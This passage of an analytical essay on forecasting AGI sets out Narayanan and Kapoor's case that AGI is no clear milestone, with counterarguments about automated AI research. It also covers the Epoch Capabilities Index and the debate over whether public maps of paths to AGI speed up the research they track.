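Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AGI itself isn't a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it quickly affected the war. They think AGI's arrival will be neither obvious nor quick to have effects, because no particular level of capability has special significance and the effects of AI depend on how people use it.

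A company that built AGI would not transform the economy immediately, because other firms would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments would have to adapt the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They think companies can keep even very capable AI under human oversight, and have business reasons to do so.

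Critics of treating AGI as a milestone find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, nobody can tell whether a system qualifies until AI has spread through the economy. However capable an AI was, for instance, it could not do everything a medical researcher does unless society let it run large experiments on people. If AGI means a system that thinks as people do, nobody knows how to observe that. If it means passing a set of tests, developers will train for the tests. On this view, people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

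Later events support them on whether people would recognise AGI. In 2025, Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities were very uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he described Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space. Two months later, forecasters were still revising their dates for AGI.

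People who expect automated research to speed up progress reasonably argue that AI companies can use their own models as soon as they work, without waiting for the rest of the economy. If each generation of models improved the next, crossing the threshold for automated research (E) could have sudden effects even if reaching AGI in general did not.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, sees an early sign of such a loop in GPU kernels, the low-level programs that tell AI chips how to carry out a calculation. Fable wrote one that ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised baseline, compared with 14.4 times for Opus 4.8 and 4.3 times for GPT-5.5. Faster kernels let a company do more training and research with the same chips, so a model that writes them is helping fairly directly to build AI.

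Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research would still run into bottlenecks. Computing is limited and expensive, some data can come only from people or the physical world, and researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. A better kernel eases the first bottleneck but not the others. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the bottlenecks have not prevented a substantial acceleration, but it doesn't show whether each speedup will keep leading to another.

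Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about this, and they support early-warning systems for AI that improves itself. But they think AGI could arrive well before or well after such self-improvement. Both sides therefore have reason to watch E, even though only one expects it to transform the world quickly. The date a map gives for E matters a great deal, but its date for AGI may mainly reflect which definition the forecaster chose.

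### Milestones and the Epoch Capabilities Index

If no single threshold marks AGI, forecasters might do better to track a continuous measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It treats a model's score on a benchmark roughly as follows:

expected score = f( a × (C − D) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and f is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder tests when old ones become too easy.

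The index can show progress that milestones miss. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, but a list of milestones might not show this gain. Epoch's trials of its own work are another example, since a record of passes and failures would show no change between February and October.

However, two models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software version, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Someone watching for automated research might care more about the software score than the total.

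A model's overall score can also change even if the model doesn't. By late October, Epoch listed Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, presumably because it had more test results. Mantell and Stewart advise caution about some scores on the cybersecurity version because those scores are based on only a few tests.

A more basic limit of the index is that no score on it means AGI. A forecaster can extend the trend to 200 but cannot say what a model with that score would be able to do. An ability that no benchmark tests, such as retaining what a model learns over months, has no effect on the score. Milestones are better here because they can show that one ability is missing while everything else improves. The two measures work best together, because the index shows how fast AI is improving and the milestones show which abilities people have not yet seen in it.

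### Whether a good map speeds up the research it tracks

The more accurate a map of paths to AGI is, the more it might help people build the technology it is meant to warn about. Gruetzemacher and Paradice hoped that a map would benefit research on human-level AI, and wrote that they "truly see little downside" to making one. They thought that, at worst, the field would gain an updated map but no real understanding.

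Two years later, Cremer and Whittlestone described that hoped-for benefit as a risk. When experts discuss which milestones unlock many others, they also identify the most valuable research projects and improve the field's plans. These milestones, called canaries, are by definition good investments for an ambitious laboratory. A wrong map could also do harm by drawing attention and resources away from more important issues.

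Cremer and Whittlestone conclude that people should use the method cautiously rather than abandon it. Early warning gives society time to debate and influence a technology, and a map can give expert knowledge to people who currently have little say. They expect these benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. They also think that without a map, policymakers would rely on individual scholars' guesses, which would probably be wrong more often than a structured group judgement.

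They don't measure either side of this balance, but it probably favours making maps. The largest AI companies already employ many people to decide what to work on next, so they would learn relatively little from a public map. Governments and the public know much less to begin with. The effect on smaller laboratories is harder to judge, because a good map could help them catch up.

The risk also depends on what the organisers publish. A milestone such as "A system finishes month-long projects unaided" gives a researcher a goal but no method. A technology layer that identifies the most likely way to update a model without damaging its older skills is more useful to a competitor. Organisers could publish the milestones and keep that layer private, but then outsiders could not check the reasons for the arrows.
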